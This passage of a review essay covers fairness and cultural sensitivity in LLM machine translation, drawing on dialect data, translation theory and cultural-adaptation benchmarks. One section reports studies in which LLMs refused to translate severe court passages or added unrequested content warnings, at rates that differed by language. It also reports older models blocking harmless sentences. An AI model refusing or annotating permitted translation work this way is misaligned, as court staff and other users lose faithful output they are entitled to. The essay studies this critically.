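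The test set is another reason for doubt. The collection contains only 459 Idah sentences, so training on 444 of them leaves at most 15 for testing. If the researchers tested the model on more, some test sentences were also in its training data, and the 13.2 is too high. A fairer experiment would train the mixed model on 444 sentences too, keep the test sentences separate, and report results for every dialect. Igala speakers would also judge the translations, which Etuh and Jiya have not yet had them do.

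The Arabic competition gives somewhat better evidence for adding data in particular dialects. In another task, teams translated English dialogues into 13 varieties of Arabic, but the original training data contained no Libyan or Sudanese Arabic. When the team Thakaa added a component trained on examples of these two dialects, its average score across all 13 varieties rose from 29.59 to 30.42.

### Source languages and political groups

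Translation quality can also depend on the source language and who is speaking. Lerner and Yvon (2025), in *Assessing the Political Fairness of Multilingual LLMs*, used speeches from the European Parliament, which exist in official versions in many languages. They had five LLMs with downloadable weights translate 23,386 sentences between 21 languages, in all 420 directions.

To avoid comparing scores across target languages, they ranked the 20 source languages by BLEU separately for each target language, giving the worst 0 points and the best 19. If the source language made no difference, each one would average 9.5. English averaged 18.9 with every model, while Lithuanian averaged between 0.2 and 1.2. The BLEU scores themselves also differed widely, with Llama 3.1 70B's translations into English scoring 48.7 from Spanish but 33.2 from Lithuanian.

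The amount of training data is probably not the only explanation. Bulgarian ranked above French and German with every model, although far more text exists in those two languages. Also, most of the "source" sentences were themselves official translations. If the Parliament's translators often worked from an English version, the reference translations would follow the English wording closely, which would give English an advantage in this test.

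Lerner and Yvon then ranked eight political groups in the same way within each of the 420 directions, giving 0 points to the worst translated and 7 to the best. The centre-right EPP, the centre-left S&D and the liberal ALDE generally did best, while the left-wing NGL and members without a group generally did worst. Measured by COMET, the EPP averaged between 5.8 and 6.7 points and the NGL between 0.3 and 0.9, compared with 3.5 for an even result. The models therefore seem to favour large mainstream groups over outsiders, rather than the left over the right.

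Ranks show how consistent a difference is, but not how large. In Llama 3.1 70B's translations into English, the S&D scored 41.6 and the NGL 39.8, a small gap compared with the 15 points between Spanish and Lithuanian. The results also depend on the measure used, as the Greens' group came out about average by BLEU but near the bottom by COMET.

Different groups also talk about different topics, some of which are harder to translate. Lerner and Yvon found that topic and party each had a separate effect, so topic explains only part of the difference. They relied entirely on automatic scores, and COMET may be biased toward the phrasing of mainstream speeches. Before anyone concludes that LLMs disadvantage small parties, human translators should compare a sample of the speeches without knowing who gave them.

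### Better models are not always fairer

Developers might hope that these gaps will close as models improve. Hu, Vulić and Korhonen (2025), in *Quantifying Language Disparities in Multilingual Large Language Models*, examined 1,364 published scores from 13 models and variants on general language tasks, such as answering questions. For each language and task, they estimated the score that a typical model would achieve, which they call the performance potential. They then calculated:

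performance realisation ratio = actual score / performance potential

A model is fair by this measure if its ratio is similar in every language. GPT-4 performed better overall than two older and much smaller models, mBERT and mT5-Base, but its ratios varied more between languages. A model can therefore perform better overall without being fairer. But across three successive OpenAI models, performance rose and the differences between languages shrank. All of these models are now old, and the study did not focus on translation, so it does not show whether today's best translation systems perform more evenly across languages than earlier ones.

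The method also corrects averages inflated by easy tasks. Haitian Creole appeared in only one of the 11 data sets, and most models did well on that one, so a plain average placed it among the ten best-served languages. It dropped to 34th after Hu and colleagues allowed for the difficulty of each task.

Their standard is less demanding for developers than a guaranteed minimum. Suppose a typical model scores 80 in Spanish and 20 in Igala. A new model with the same scores would count as perfectly fair because it reaches the potential of both languages, but it would be of little use to an Igala speaker. The measure can show whether one model performs worse in a language than others do, but not whether they all perform badly in it.

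### Supported and supported well

A list of supported languages shows only that a system will produce some output in each, and the number of models available for a language is not much more informative. *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (2026) reports that Breton, with about 200,000 speakers, has as many language models as Igbo, with about 31 million. This suggests that developers do not focus on languages in proportion to their number of speakers, but it does not show whether the models for either language are any good.

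A system can also handle a language inefficiently before translation begins. LLMs split text into fragments called tokens, and the rules for splitting depend on the text their developers used. *Tokenization and Representation Biases in Multilingual Models on Dialectal NLP Tasks* (Kanjirangat, Samardžić and colleagues, 2025) reports that mBERT needs 26% more tokens for German than for the same content in English, and 119% more for Kannada, an Indian language with its own script. Where a service charges by the token, Kannada speakers would pay more than twice as much as English speakers for the same text. Longer sequences are also harder for a model to process.

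The effect of a higher token count can depend on the task. In two of the three models that Kanjirangat and colleagues compared, a higher count went with better dialect identification, perhaps because splitting words into small fragments preserved differences in spelling. It also went with worse performance at finding the answer to a question in a text. They did not test translation, but they argue that claims that a model supports a language can hide mismatches of this kind.

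A developer who claims to support a language well would need results for each language and dialect, judged by people who speak it, and would need to state which uses the quality is good enough for. The label "Arabic" in a language menu is too broad. In the competition's English dialogues, the winning system scored 42.9 in Syrian and 20.2 in Mauritanian, but an app that offered both as "Arabic" would not warn Mauritanian users of the lower score.

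## What cultural sensitivity requires of a translation

A Hindi news report describes a priest bathing a *mūrti*, the image of a deity in a Hindu temple. Dictionaries give "idol" as a translation, and an English version that uses it can be accurate, fluent and polite to its readers. Some Hindus would still object, because the Bible's attacks on idols have made the English word suggest false worship. "Statue" avoids the insult but doesn't convey that the image is worshipped. A translator could convey this with "sacred image", or keep *mūrti* and explain it.

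Cultural sensitivity means choosing between such versions by considering what something means to the people it comes from and how the intended readers will take it. Accuracy and fluency do not guarantee it, as the "idol" example shows. Neither does politeness, which concerns the relationship between a writer and the person addressed. A visitor could write a courteous email to a temple and use "idol" throughout. Cultural sensitivity also covers people a text describes but does not address, who may never see the translation.

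### Close to the source, or the same effect

A *mūrti* is a culture-specific item, a word or phrase whose meaning depends on a particular culture. Translation scholars have long disagreed about how to translate such items. The Open University's *Semantic vs communicative translation part 2* summarises two approaches that Peter Newmark distinguished. Semantic translation renders the exact contextual meaning of the original as closely as the grammar of the second language allows. Communicative translation tries to have the same effect on its readers as the original had on its own readers.

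Semantic translations tend to be awkward and more specific than the original, while communicative ones are smoother but use general terms in difficult passages. Reducing the Chinese *kàng* to "bed", for example, would suit a communicative translation better than a semantic one. Newmark also allowed communicative translators to correct the logic of a badly written text and cut its repetitions, but making such changes to a witness statement would be a serious concern.

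The idea of equal effect owes much to Eugene Nida, an American linguist who advised Bible translators. His *Principles of Correspondence* (1964) contrasts formal equivalence, which matches the form and content of the message, with dynamic equivalence, which aims to give new readers the same relationship to the message that the original readers had. In Romans 16:16, Paul tells Christians to greet one another with a "holy kiss". A formal translation keeps the kiss and adds a footnote about ancient greetings. Nida's example of dynamic equivalence is J. B. Phillips's version, "give one another a hearty handshake all around". Similarly, a translator could write "white as egret feathers" instead of "white as snow" for readers who have never seen snow.

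Newmark doubted that equal effect is always possible. Munday (2016) explains that Newmark thought the principle useless for texts remote from the reader in time and place, such as Homer in modern English. *Towards a Better General Theory of Equivalent Effect* (1996) reports that Newmark also thought Nida too considerate to readers at the author's expense. It adds that Nida left it unclear whether cultural adaptations are legitimate.

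### Venuti's case against fluency

Venuti (1995), in *The Translator's Invisibility*, made a political objection to natural-sounding translation. Lawrence Venuti, an American translator and scholar, quotes a colleague who compares a good translation to a pane of glass that nobody notices unless it has scratches or bubbles. He then collects decades of book reviews that praise translations into English for being fluent and fault them for being "wooden". His argument runs roughly as follows:

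1. English-language publishers, reviewers and readers accept a translation when it reads as if its author had written it in English.
2. To achieve this, translators replace what is unfamiliar with something familiar, and publishers favour books that allow it.
3. Because the result reads so smoothly, readers do not notice the replacement. They take their own values for those of the foreign author.
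4. English-speaking countries sell many books abroad and translate few, so this habit reinforces an unequal exchange between cultures.

Venuti calls such adaptation domestication and says it gives readers "the narcissistic experience of recognizing their own culture in a cultural other". He recommends foreignization, which keeps the difference visible by departing from what readers expect, for example through unusual wording or by choosing books that the local canon leaves out. The handshake in Phillips's Romans illustrates his concern, because readers learn nothing about how early Christians greeted each other and have no reason to suspect that anything is missing.

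But one bad example does not refute Nida's principle. Translationista's *Farewell, Dynamic Equivalencer* (2011), by a translator who counts herself among Venuti's followers, describes a lecture in which Venuti concluded from the faults of the handshake example that equivalent effect fails in general. It calls this a logical fallacy. The egret feathers example holds up much better against his criticism, because the snow itself hardly matters in a comparison about whiteness.

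A stronger reply is that readers have different needs. Nida points out that someone reading for pleasure needs a different translation from someone assembling a complicated machine, and that people who have just learned to read need a different one from specialists. Venuti writes about literary translators, who can expect readers to make an effort, but a patient reading a leaflet about insulin should not have to struggle to understand it.

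His argument also depends on the direction of translation. He presents foreignization as resistance to the dominance of English, so it does not support keeping English idioms recognizable in a machine translation from English into Igala. Keeping them would extend the influence of English, and adapting the text to Igala readers would do more for the less powerful culture.

A literal machine translation does not count as foreignization just because it sounds strange. *Malign Woodpeckers and Other Hegemonic Behavior*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, discusses a remark by Ren Zhengfei, the founder of the Chinese company Huawei. He used the phrase *shā chū yī tiáo xuèlù*, literally "kill out a bloody road", which is a stock phrase of generals and heroes in Chinese fiction. A reasonable English version would be "fight our way out". An article instead quoted him as urging people to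 "blaze us a trail of blood", and some British and Australian media reported that Huawei was threatening the West. The literal wording kept the Chinese image but made Ren sound murderous, so it was not a culturally respectful translation.

### Translating Cao Cao

When someone turns up just after being mentioned, Chinese speakers may say *Shuō Cáo Cāo, Cáo Cāo dào* ("Speak of Cao Cao, and Cao Cao arrives"). Yabla's *Chinese English Pinyin Dictionary* describes Cao Cao (155–220) as a statesman, general and poet, and also as the main villain of the novel *Romance of the Three Kingdoms*. If two colleagues are discussing Li when Li walks in, and one uses the saying, an English translator has at least four options.

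| Translation | What it gains | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| "Speak of Cao Cao, and Cao Cao arrives" | The historical figure and the shape of the saying | Readers who don't know the name may think that Cao Cao has come in |
| "Speak of the devil" | Immediate understanding, and the light tone | All trace of Chinese history, with a Christian figure in its place |
| "We were just talking about you" | A clear meaning that is unlikely to offend anyone | The idiom and its humour |
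| The literal version with a note on who Cao Cao was | Understanding as well as the cultural reference | Speed, and most of the joke |

In their guidelines for scoring translations, Yuan and colleagues use a Chinese saying as an example of cultural adaptation. They rate "Well, speak of the devil" above the literal "It is truly speaking Cao Cao, Cao Cao arrives". Most readers would agree, but the literal version is also bad English. The comparison would be more informative if both versions were equally well written.

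"Speak of the devil" also fits some uses of the Cao Cao saying better than others. In the USC Digital Folklore Archives' *Speak of Cao Cao*, a student from Beijing says she usually uses it about people she doesn't want to see, though she has also heard that Cao Cao once saved someone who had spoken his name. ChinLingo's *Speak of the devil, and he appears*, a page for language learners, quotes an exam question in which "Cao Cao" stands for "the people I am waiting for", and traces the saying to the story of an emperor in danger. If the new arrival is a much-loved grandmother, "devil" may suggest mischief that the Chinese speaker did not intend. The difference is small because English speakers mostly use the phrase as a joke, but it might not suit a church newsletter.

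Nida says translations differ because of the nature of the message, the purpose of the author and translator, and the audience. All three affect the choice here. A film subtitle stays on screen for a couple of seconds, so "speak of the devil" is probably best. In a novel whose characters go on to argue about whether Cao Cao was a villain, the translator needs his name. A textbook for learners of Chinese should have the literal version and the explanation. For a message to a customer, "We were just talking about you" is enough. A translation app that receives only the sentence cannot distinguish these cases.

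### When the source is offensive

People who rely on a translation may need to see the insults in the source, so cultural sensitivity does not necessarily require removing them. A translation can preserve the offence of a racist slur with a word of similar force, or soften it with a weaker one. It can also be insulting where the source is not.

In court testimony, a witness may quote the slur that a defendant shouted during an attack. The translator should preserve it, because the exact word can be evidence of a racist motive, and replacing it with "a rude name" could change the verdict. If the target language has no slur for the same group, the translator can keep the original word and explain how offensive it is.

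A novelist may use a slur to show what a character is like. Softening it in translation would make a racist character more pleasant than the novelist intended and could spoil the point of the scene. But a translator has more freedom with a novel than in court, because the reader needs the effect of the word more than a record of it. She might choose a slur that suits the period, or leave out a repeated one that adds nothing, provided the character remains as hateful as before.

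In a translated customer chat, the support agent needs to know that a message is abusive, and may need the exact words to report a threat, but she does not necessarily need to read slurs in full repeatedly. The system could hide a slur behind a label such as "racist insult" and let her reveal it. Silently replacing the slur with "idiot" would leave her unaware of the racism. If the agent writes a harmless reply, no purpose could justify a slur in the customer's translation.

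### Offence that the system adds

Developers have paid most attention to this last problem, which they call added toxicity. *No Language Left Behind* (2022), which describes a translation model for about 200 languages, holds that a general-purpose system should translate toxic language in the source faithfully but add none of its own. Added toxicity can come from a mistranslated word or from a hallucination, a word that corresponds to nothing in the source.

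*Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale* (2022) measured how often translation adds toxic language that was not in the source, using more than 472,000 English sentences about people of different demographic groups, translated into 164 languages. The rate ranged from 0% to 5% of translations, depending on the language. It tended to be highest in languages with little training data, and in sentences about sexual orientation, gender and sex, or ability. Because the added toxic language affected some groups more than others, it is a bias as well as an error.

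The researchers also measured how much the source sentence contributed to each translation. A low contribution suggests that the model was making words up, and the contribution was significantly related to toxicity in 84% of the languages studied. They therefore recommended removing mistranslations from the training data and reducing hallucination. Human reviewers confirmed the added toxicity in eight translation directions, but the rates describe a system from 2022. *Seamless* (2023), a paper on a family of speech translation models, described measures against added toxicity that were built into the systems.

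LLMs can add offence in less obvious ways. *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation* (Skórski, 2026) gives the example of a Reddit user who asked about "sleeping with her to break them up". The Polish translation used *przeleciałem ją*, which is much coarser. A search for swear words could easily miss this, because the verb's ordinary meaning is "to fly across". The prompt included an instruction to translate slang and vulgarity into natural Polish equivalents, which may have made the model more likely to add vulgarity.

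### Does the moral content survive?

Skórski mainly asked whether a translation keeps the moral content of a text, which matters for softening as well. He had Claude Sonnet 4.6 translate 51,744 English posts from Reddit and Twitter into Polish. Human annotators had already labelled the posts with the five foundations of a theory in moral psychology: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. "Respect your elders", for instance, would count as authority.

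If translation destroyed these moral cues, a classifier should recognise them less accurately in the Polish. Skórski trained a simple classifier on each language and compared their AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random post with a given label above a random post without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For care, the AUROC on the Reddit posts was 0.850 in English and 0.843 in Polish. Across 50 comparisons by topic and foundation, the median drop was 0.018.

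An LLM judge also checked about 200 translations from each of ten groups of posts. It found no problem in 94.6% of them, minor faults such as a softened tone in 3.9%, and errors such as a reversed meaning or a refusal to translate in 1.5%. The judge was also a version of Claude Sonnet, so it may have overlooked mistakes it would make itself.

These results show that enough moral language survives translation for a computer to sort posts by theme. We don't know whether Polish readers would reach the same moral judgments, because nobody asked them and the Polish posts kept their English labels. A classifier can also recognise a post about police violence from its topic, even if the translation has turned a furious accusation into a mild complaint.

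The evidence is weakest for the most offensive texts. On posts from a hate speech collection, the English classifier scored only 0.51 to 0.60, so translation could not have lowered its performance much. With fuller training, a larger model reached about 0.68 on fairness in both languages. Skórski also found the largest overall drop for authority, and attributes it to differences in how Poles express authority. But the Polish posts were translated from the same English texts rather than written by Poles, so a loss in translation or a classifier that handles Polish less well would explain the drop at least as easily.

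Attempts to measure softening directly have had problems. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a paper on a multilingual safety filter, describes using an LLM to check whether translations of harmful requests kept their intent. In a trial with Amharic, an Ethiopian language, the LLM rejected 29 of 30 translations that a manual review found accurate. A developer who relied on the LLM would conclude that nearly every Amharic translation had been softened.

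### Refusals and warnings

Refusals are visible, so researchers can count them more reliably. The Swiss Federal Supreme Court uses small LLMs on its own computers to draft translations, and its criminal cases contain detailed descriptions of violence and sexual abuse. In *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*, Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026) built a test from 100 severe passages in published rulings. They prepared each passage in German, French, Italian and English, mostly by machine translation, and ran every request three times. Three LLM judges then voted on whether the model had refused or added a warning about the content.

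| Model | Translations refused | Translations with a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.4% | 9.4% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 7.0% | 0.0% |
| Apertus 70B | 0.2% | 8.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.2% | 26.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Gemma would score nearly perfectly on a test that counted only refusals, but it attached warnings to over a quarter of its translations. A warning that a passage describes a horrific act is not part of the ruling, and Wuhrmann and colleagues note that court staff can perceive it as an attempt to influence their view of the case. They chose the passages for their severity, so the rates would be lower for ordinary court documents. They also tried to score the softening of language in the translations, but the judges' scores were too inconsistent.

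The target language greatly affected how often the models refused or added warnings. Llama refused 13.6% of requests for a French translation and 1.9% of those for a German one. Gemma added warnings to 41.2% of its English translations and to 20% to 24% of those in other languages. Since the passages were the same, the likely cause is uneven safety training across languages. French-speaking and German-speaking citizens of the same country could therefore get different service from the same model. Refusals also varied by chance, as a model sometimes refused a request it had accepted on another attempt.

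Older models behaved similarly with much milder texts. *MultiSlav* (2025) reports that GPT-3.5 returned nothing for 0.55% of translations of a standard test set. One model translated "When the official arrived, the apartment exploded" into Polish, but its content filter blocked the sentence in Czech. *Translate, then Detect* (2025) found that a model trained further for translation refused less often than the general-purpose Llama 3 in every language tested, so refusals are not inevitable when using LLMs.

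Refusals may also depend on whom a text insults. In *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, Im, Yuan and Färber (2026) asked nine LLMs to rewrite hate speech without the hate. The models refused disproportionately often when the text attacked people for their nationality, religion or political ideology. Rewriting is a different task from translation, so this is only indirect evidence. If translation follows the same pattern, people who receive religious abuse in another language would find it harder than others to get it translated for the police.

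### Is a translator only a messenger?

Anyone who objects to all softening and refusal may be relying on the view that a translator is only a messenger. Spelled out, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The author alone determines what a text says.
2. A translator can pass on all of it without adding or removing anything.
3. Someone who only passes on a message does not answer for its content or effects.
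4. So a translator should translate everything, and does not answer for any harm the text does.

A translator cannot pass on everything unchanged. Nida writes that there can be "no fully exact translations" and that translators cannot avoid some interpretation. For example, two languages seldom have slurs that insult the same group with the same force. Venuti would add that a translation's transparency is an illusion, which translators create by hiding the many choices they have made.

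Translators can be responsible for the effects of what they translate. A translator who knowingly helps a violent group to recruit readers has contributed to the harm, even if every sentence is accurate. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (Chu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) cites the ethical code of an international translators' association, which, by the paper's account, requires members to refuse material that could harm the public interest. The paper also mentions prosecutions over the translation of extremist texts.

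Chu and colleagues tested nine LLMs with harmful texts and found that, on average, about half of the translation requests led to a harmful response. Their test counts a faithful translation of a harmful text as a failure, while the Swiss test counts a refusal as one. Translating such a text faithfully can be right when a court clerk asks for it and wrong when a propagandist does, but a model that receives only the text and an instruction to translate it has little information for telling which of them is asking.

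A more modest version of the messenger view survives these objections. Even if perfect transmission is impossible, a translator can try to keep the force of the original, add no offence, and tell the reader about anything changed or left out. This is close to the standard in *No Language Left Behind*, but adds a duty of disclosure. It suits most texts, because most people who need an offensive text translated want to know what somebody said. The translator would refuse only material that would itself help someone do serious harm.

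### Who speaks for a culture?

Members of a source culture can disagree about what respect requires, though advice to respect that culture assumes they agree. Many Indian newspapers write "idol" in English without disrespect, while some Hindus find the word insulting. The Beijing student and the Chinese exam associate Cao Cao with different kinds of visitor. Venuti rejects the idea that a foreign text contains a fixed foreign essence, and describes readers as divided too. He criticises Nida for ruling out "substandard grammar or vulgar wording" even in Bibles for minority groups, since this favours one dialect and its speakers over others.

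Experts also disagree. Yuan and colleagues had two professional bilingual annotators score 100 translations in each direction for cultural adaptation. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which, if ties are ignored, is:

τ = (pairs ranked in the same order − pairs ranked in opposite orders) / all pairs

The result was 0.42, so the annotators would have put about 71% of pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. Agreement was the same on whether a translation sounded natural (0.42) and slightly higher on fidelity (0.49). Annotators may therefore disagree about culture no more than they do about style, but one annotator's score is a poor guide to what a whole community thinks.

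Majority opinion is a poor guide to whether a word is insulting, because most speakers of a language may consider a word for a minority harmless while the people it refers to do not. Developers should give more weight to the view of those people, because they bear the harm. Members of the minority can also disagree among themselves, for example about a slur that some of them have reclaimed as a term of pride. A translator then has to consider who is speaking, since the same word can be friendly from a member of the group and hostile from an outsider.

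Governments also claim to speak for cultures. Carpuat and colleagues mention that some generative AI tools censor charged historical events, and warn that this reinforces unequal power between cultures. Citizens who remember the events differently from the official version belong to the nation too, even though an official might defend the censorship as respect for the nation. A system that altered these citizens' accounts to match the official version would favor the government over the system's own users.

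A translation represents a particular author, who may well disagree with most of their compatriots. If a Hindu writer uses *mūrti* and has called it an "idol" in her own English articles, a translator can use that word too. When the author's preference is unknown, "sacred image" is a safer default, since it loses little meaning and few people would object to it. Cao Cao has no comparable default, because every version loses something that some readers would want to keep.

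## How cultural sensitivity is tested, and what the tests found

A saying like *Shuō Cáo Cāo, Cáo Cāo dào* has no single correct translation, so a test of cultural sensitivity cannot just count right answers. Most researchers use the same basic design instead:

1. They collect sentences that contain culture-specific items, such as dishes, festivals and idioms, usually with a human translation of each sentence.
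2. They have several systems translate the sentences.
3. People or an LLM judge score the translations, either as a whole or only on the cultural phrase.

The results depend heavily on the choices researchers make at each step, such as which phrases to count as cultural and whose opinion to ask.

### An early test built from Wikipedia

Yao, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Machine Translation with Cultural Awareness*, wanted to build a large test with little human labour. They took sentences that exist in both English and another language from Wikipedia and other sources. Software identified the things each sentence mentions and kept those in 18 Wikipedia categories, which the researchers had matched to Newmark's types of culture-specific item. This produced 6,948 sentence pairs, each matching English with Chinese, French, Spanish, Hindi, Tamil or Telugu. The culture-specific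 items come from 235 countries and regions.

Many of these items have no established translation. Wikidata, the database that accompanies Wikipedia, listed one for over nine tenths of the Chinese set but for less than a tenth of the Telugu set. Yao and colleagues therefore used two scores. CSI-Match checks whether a known translation of the item appears in the output, and tolerates small differences in spelling:

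CSI-Match = 100 × max [1 − d(t, s)]

Here *t* is any known translation of the item, *s* is any stretch of the output, and *d* is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one into the other, divided by their length. If a system wrote "polento" for "polenta", one letter in seven would be wrong, so it would score about 86.

For items without a known translation, a native speaker or GPT-4o compares the system's version with the human reference and picks the one that is easier to understand. The score is the share of comparisons the system wins. GPT-4o made most of the comparisons, and its scores on 200 translations correlated at 0.96 with a native speaker's.

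The systems in this test, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, are long out of date, but one example is still useful. An English sentence mentions a main dish eaten "just like polenta concia in Italy". Given a dictionary entry in the prompt, GPT-3.5 translated "polenta" as *bōlúntǎ*, which imitates the sound of the word and means nothing to most Chinese readers. Given an explanation of polenta instead, it used the Chinese for "cheese corn porridge", which both the native speaker and GPT-4o rated above the reference translation, "corn porridge". Across the items with no established translation, adding explanations from Wikipedia raised GPT-3.5's win rate from 31.7% to 41.3%.

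However, a reader who sees only "cheese corn porridge" cannot look the dish up or order it in Italy. Han and colleagues, who built the CulT-Eval collection of Chinese expressions, would probably classify this translation as neutralization. A test that rewards ease of understanding favours communicative translation from the start.

### Novels and marketing emails

Yuan and colleagues built their benchmark, CanMT, from novels including *The Great Gatsby*, *Anna Karenina* and *Don Quixote*. It covers 12 translation directions among English, Chinese, Japanese, Russian and Spanish. Software aligned the sentences of each novel with those of a published translation, LLMs picked out the culture-specific items, and human annotators removed sentence pairs that did not match or were badly translated. This left 137 passages for Chinese into Japanese, for example.

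An LLM judge, GPT-5-nano, scored every translation on five seven-point scales. Contextual accuracy measures whether the cultural item keeps the author's intended meaning, and functional equivalence measures whether the sentence still serves the same purpose, such as mocking someone. The other three scales are cultural adaptation, fidelity and naturalness. A system's overall score is the unweighted average of the five.

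Average scores ranged from 3.10 for NLLB-200, a dedicated translation model from 2022, to 5.18 for Grok-4.1. GPT-4 scored 5.14, DeepSeek-V3.2 5.08 and Google Translate 4.50. Within the Qwen2.5 family, scores rose with size, from 4.10 with 7 billion weights to 4.91 with 72 billion. Reasoning before translating added 0.09 to 0.18 points in the five models that Yuan and colleagues tested both ways.

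In *Be My Cheese?*, Van Doren, Ford and colleagues (2026) had seven LLMs translate five English marketing emails into 15 languages, using a prompt that named both the target language and the country. Five native speakers in each country, 75 people in all, rated every email as a whole from 0 to 3. They also rated 25 marked phrases on the same scale, giving 13,125 phrase ratings across all models and languages. The title comes from a cheese shop's Valentine's Day pun, "Will you brie mine?", which the models often turned into "be my cheese".

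Whole emails averaged only 1.68. GPT-5 did best with 2.10, followed by Claude Sonnet 4 with 1.97 and Mistral Medium 3.1 with 1.84. Aya Expanse 8B, a small model, averaged 1.09 overall and about 0.15 in Urdu and Swahili. Among the marked phrases, holidays averaged 2.20 and cultural concepts 2.19, well above idioms (1.65) and puns (1.45). These averages leave out phrases that a model kept in English, which happened most often with idioms, so they slightly overstate how well the models did.

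The categories are small and rather loose, with only four holidays, four idioms and four puns. The cultural concepts include "Happy Birthday" and "Zoom call", which have ready equivalents in many languages. One item listed as a holiday is the discount code NYE2026, which a translator should leave unchanged because customers have to type it exactly. The puns are hard because a translator has to invent a new joke. A failed pun weakens an advertisement but seldom insults anyone, so a low score for puns is weak evidence of cultural insensitivity.

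Still, two other tests found a similar order of difficulty. In CanMT, scores for cultural adaptation averaged 5.30 for geographical and ecological items and 4.73 for "language symbols", the lowest-scoring category. In *On the Systematic Challenges of Culturally Loaded Machine Translation*, Wang and Di (2026) had eight LLMs translate 500 passages from *Dream of the Red Chamber*, a classic Chinese novel, into Japanese. Sixteen Chinese and Japanese students and professors scored the results out of 5. Passages about material objects averaged 3.87 and those about nature 3.82, compared with 3.47 for idioms and other set expressions and 3.40 for social customs and relationships. The three tests used different languages, texts and raters, so the finding that LLMs handle concrete things better than figurative language seems solid.

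The best model in Wang and Di's test, OpenAI's o4-mini, averaged 3.89, while the published translation by Itō Sōhei averaged 4.27. The raters were not told who had produced each version, but they may well have recognised Itō's from its bracketed explanatory notes.

It is less clear that culture is the weakest part of machine translation. Wang and Di's raters gave the LLMs 3.62 for cultural appropriateness and 3.80 for both accuracy and fluency, which fits that view. Van Doren and colleagues also conclude that cultural resonance lags behind grammatical adequacy, but their raters did not score grammar separately, and they gave higher marks for suitability to the audience (2.02) than for faithfulness to the content (1.79). Yuan and colleagues published the five scores separately for 12 model versions, and every version scored highest on cultural adaptation and lowest on naturalness. Raters may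 find it easier to award a 5 for one quality than for another, so comparing scores across scales is not very informative.

### Knowing a cultural fact and using it

A system may translate an item badly because it has never learned what the item means. Yuan and colleagues tested this by asking seven models with downloadable weights multiple-choice questions about the right translation of each item. Qwen2.5-72B averaged 5.11 for contextual accuracy on sentences where it had answered all the questions correctly, and 4.52 on the rest. The other six models also scored higher on sentences where they had answered all the questions correctly, by 0.53 to 0.78 points.

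Knowledge therefore seems to help, but models that had answered every question about a sentence correctly still sometimes translated it poorly. For example, a model might pick "slack off at work" as the meaning of *mōyú* from a list, then translate the word as "touch fish" in a story. Yuan and colleagues call this a "knowledge-application gap", which a simple two-stage procedure only partly reduced.

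Multiple-choice questions probably exaggerate the gap, because recognising the right answer is easier than producing it and a model can guess. A low score can also come from a different mistake in the sentence, or from a mistake by the judge.

An older experiment by Yao and colleagues avoids the problem with guessing. They asked GPT-3.5 to explain each cultural item before translating the sentence. This gave the model no new information, yet its win rate on items without an established translation rose from 31.7% to 36.5%. GPT-3.5 apparently had some knowledge that it did not use when it translated without explaining first.

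LLMs show a similar gap in ordinary conversation. In China, a green hat implies that a man's wife is unfaithful, so giving him one as a present is offensive. In *The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) asked models directly about such taboos, and also hid them in harmless-looking requests. In English, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 71% of the direct questions correctly, but 87% of its replies to the harmless-looking requests overlooked or endorsed the offensive behaviour. The researchers designed these requests as traps, so the rate in everyday use would be lower. The parallel with translation is also loose, because a translator should normally keep a green hat that appears in the source text, perhaps with a note.

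### How often social media translations fail

Chinese social media users may praise a café with the phrase *fēnwéigǎn lāmǎn*, which translates literally as "The atmosphere feeling is pulled full" and naturally as "The vibes are immaculate". *Beyond Literal Translation* (2026) uses these two translations to explain what it calls cultural effectiveness, which requires that foreign readers grasp the writer's intent and have a comparable emotional response. Raters score each translation from 0 to 3, and those that score 0 or 1 are classed as culturally ineffective.

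The CULTURE-MT benchmark consists of 1,002 Chinese posts for translation into English. Human annotators wrote them in the style of a social platform, and an LLM then made most of them more expressive or added cultural references, so they are probably harder than ordinary posts. An LLM trained for the task scored translations by 15 models. It rated 9.2% of Gemini 3's translations and 9.4% of GPT-5's as ineffective, compared with 49.6% for the small model Qwen3-8B and 95.4% for the tiny Qwen3-0.6B. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on about 50,000 suitable translations, its share of ineffective translations fell to 14.5%. Even Gemini 3 got the top score for only 38.3% of the posts.

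The judge may also be biased towards Gemini 3's style, because Gemini 3 labelled most of the examples available for training it. Gemini 3's lead over GPT-5 is also very small.

Comments, unlike posts, often can't be understood without knowing what other people have said. One user commented on a post about a tennis tournament in Rome that they could watch anyone except "Ziwei", who had no fighting spirit. Ziwei is a character in a popular Chinese television drama, but the user meant the tennis player Alexander Zverev, whose nickname it is. *CULTURE-CMT* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Chinese social platform Xiaohongshu, tested 33 model versions on 572 such comments, with and without the surrounding discussion. The table gives the share of culturally ineffective translations for some of the models when they reasoned before translating.

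| Model | Comment alone | With the discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, further trained by the researchers | 22.9% | 17.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 20.1% | 18.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.2% | 19.4% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 23.4% | 19.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.2% | 20.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 25.3% | 24.3% |

Seeing the discussion helped nearly every model, though by very different amounts. Comments that required both context and knowledge of slang remained the hardest. The researchers' own model failed on 26.7% of them, but on only 12.3% of those that required just context. Reasoning helped only some models, and Claude Opus 5 did slightly better without it, at 22.9%.

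The order of the models in the table means little. Only 16 of the 572 comments separate the first model from the fifth, and chance could easily move a rate by three percentage points in a sample that size. The LLM judge adds uncertainty because it agreed with human annotators on whether a translation was effective in only 77% of cases, though that check used equal numbers of good and bad translations, which makes it harder than usual. The first-place model also comes from the team that built the test.

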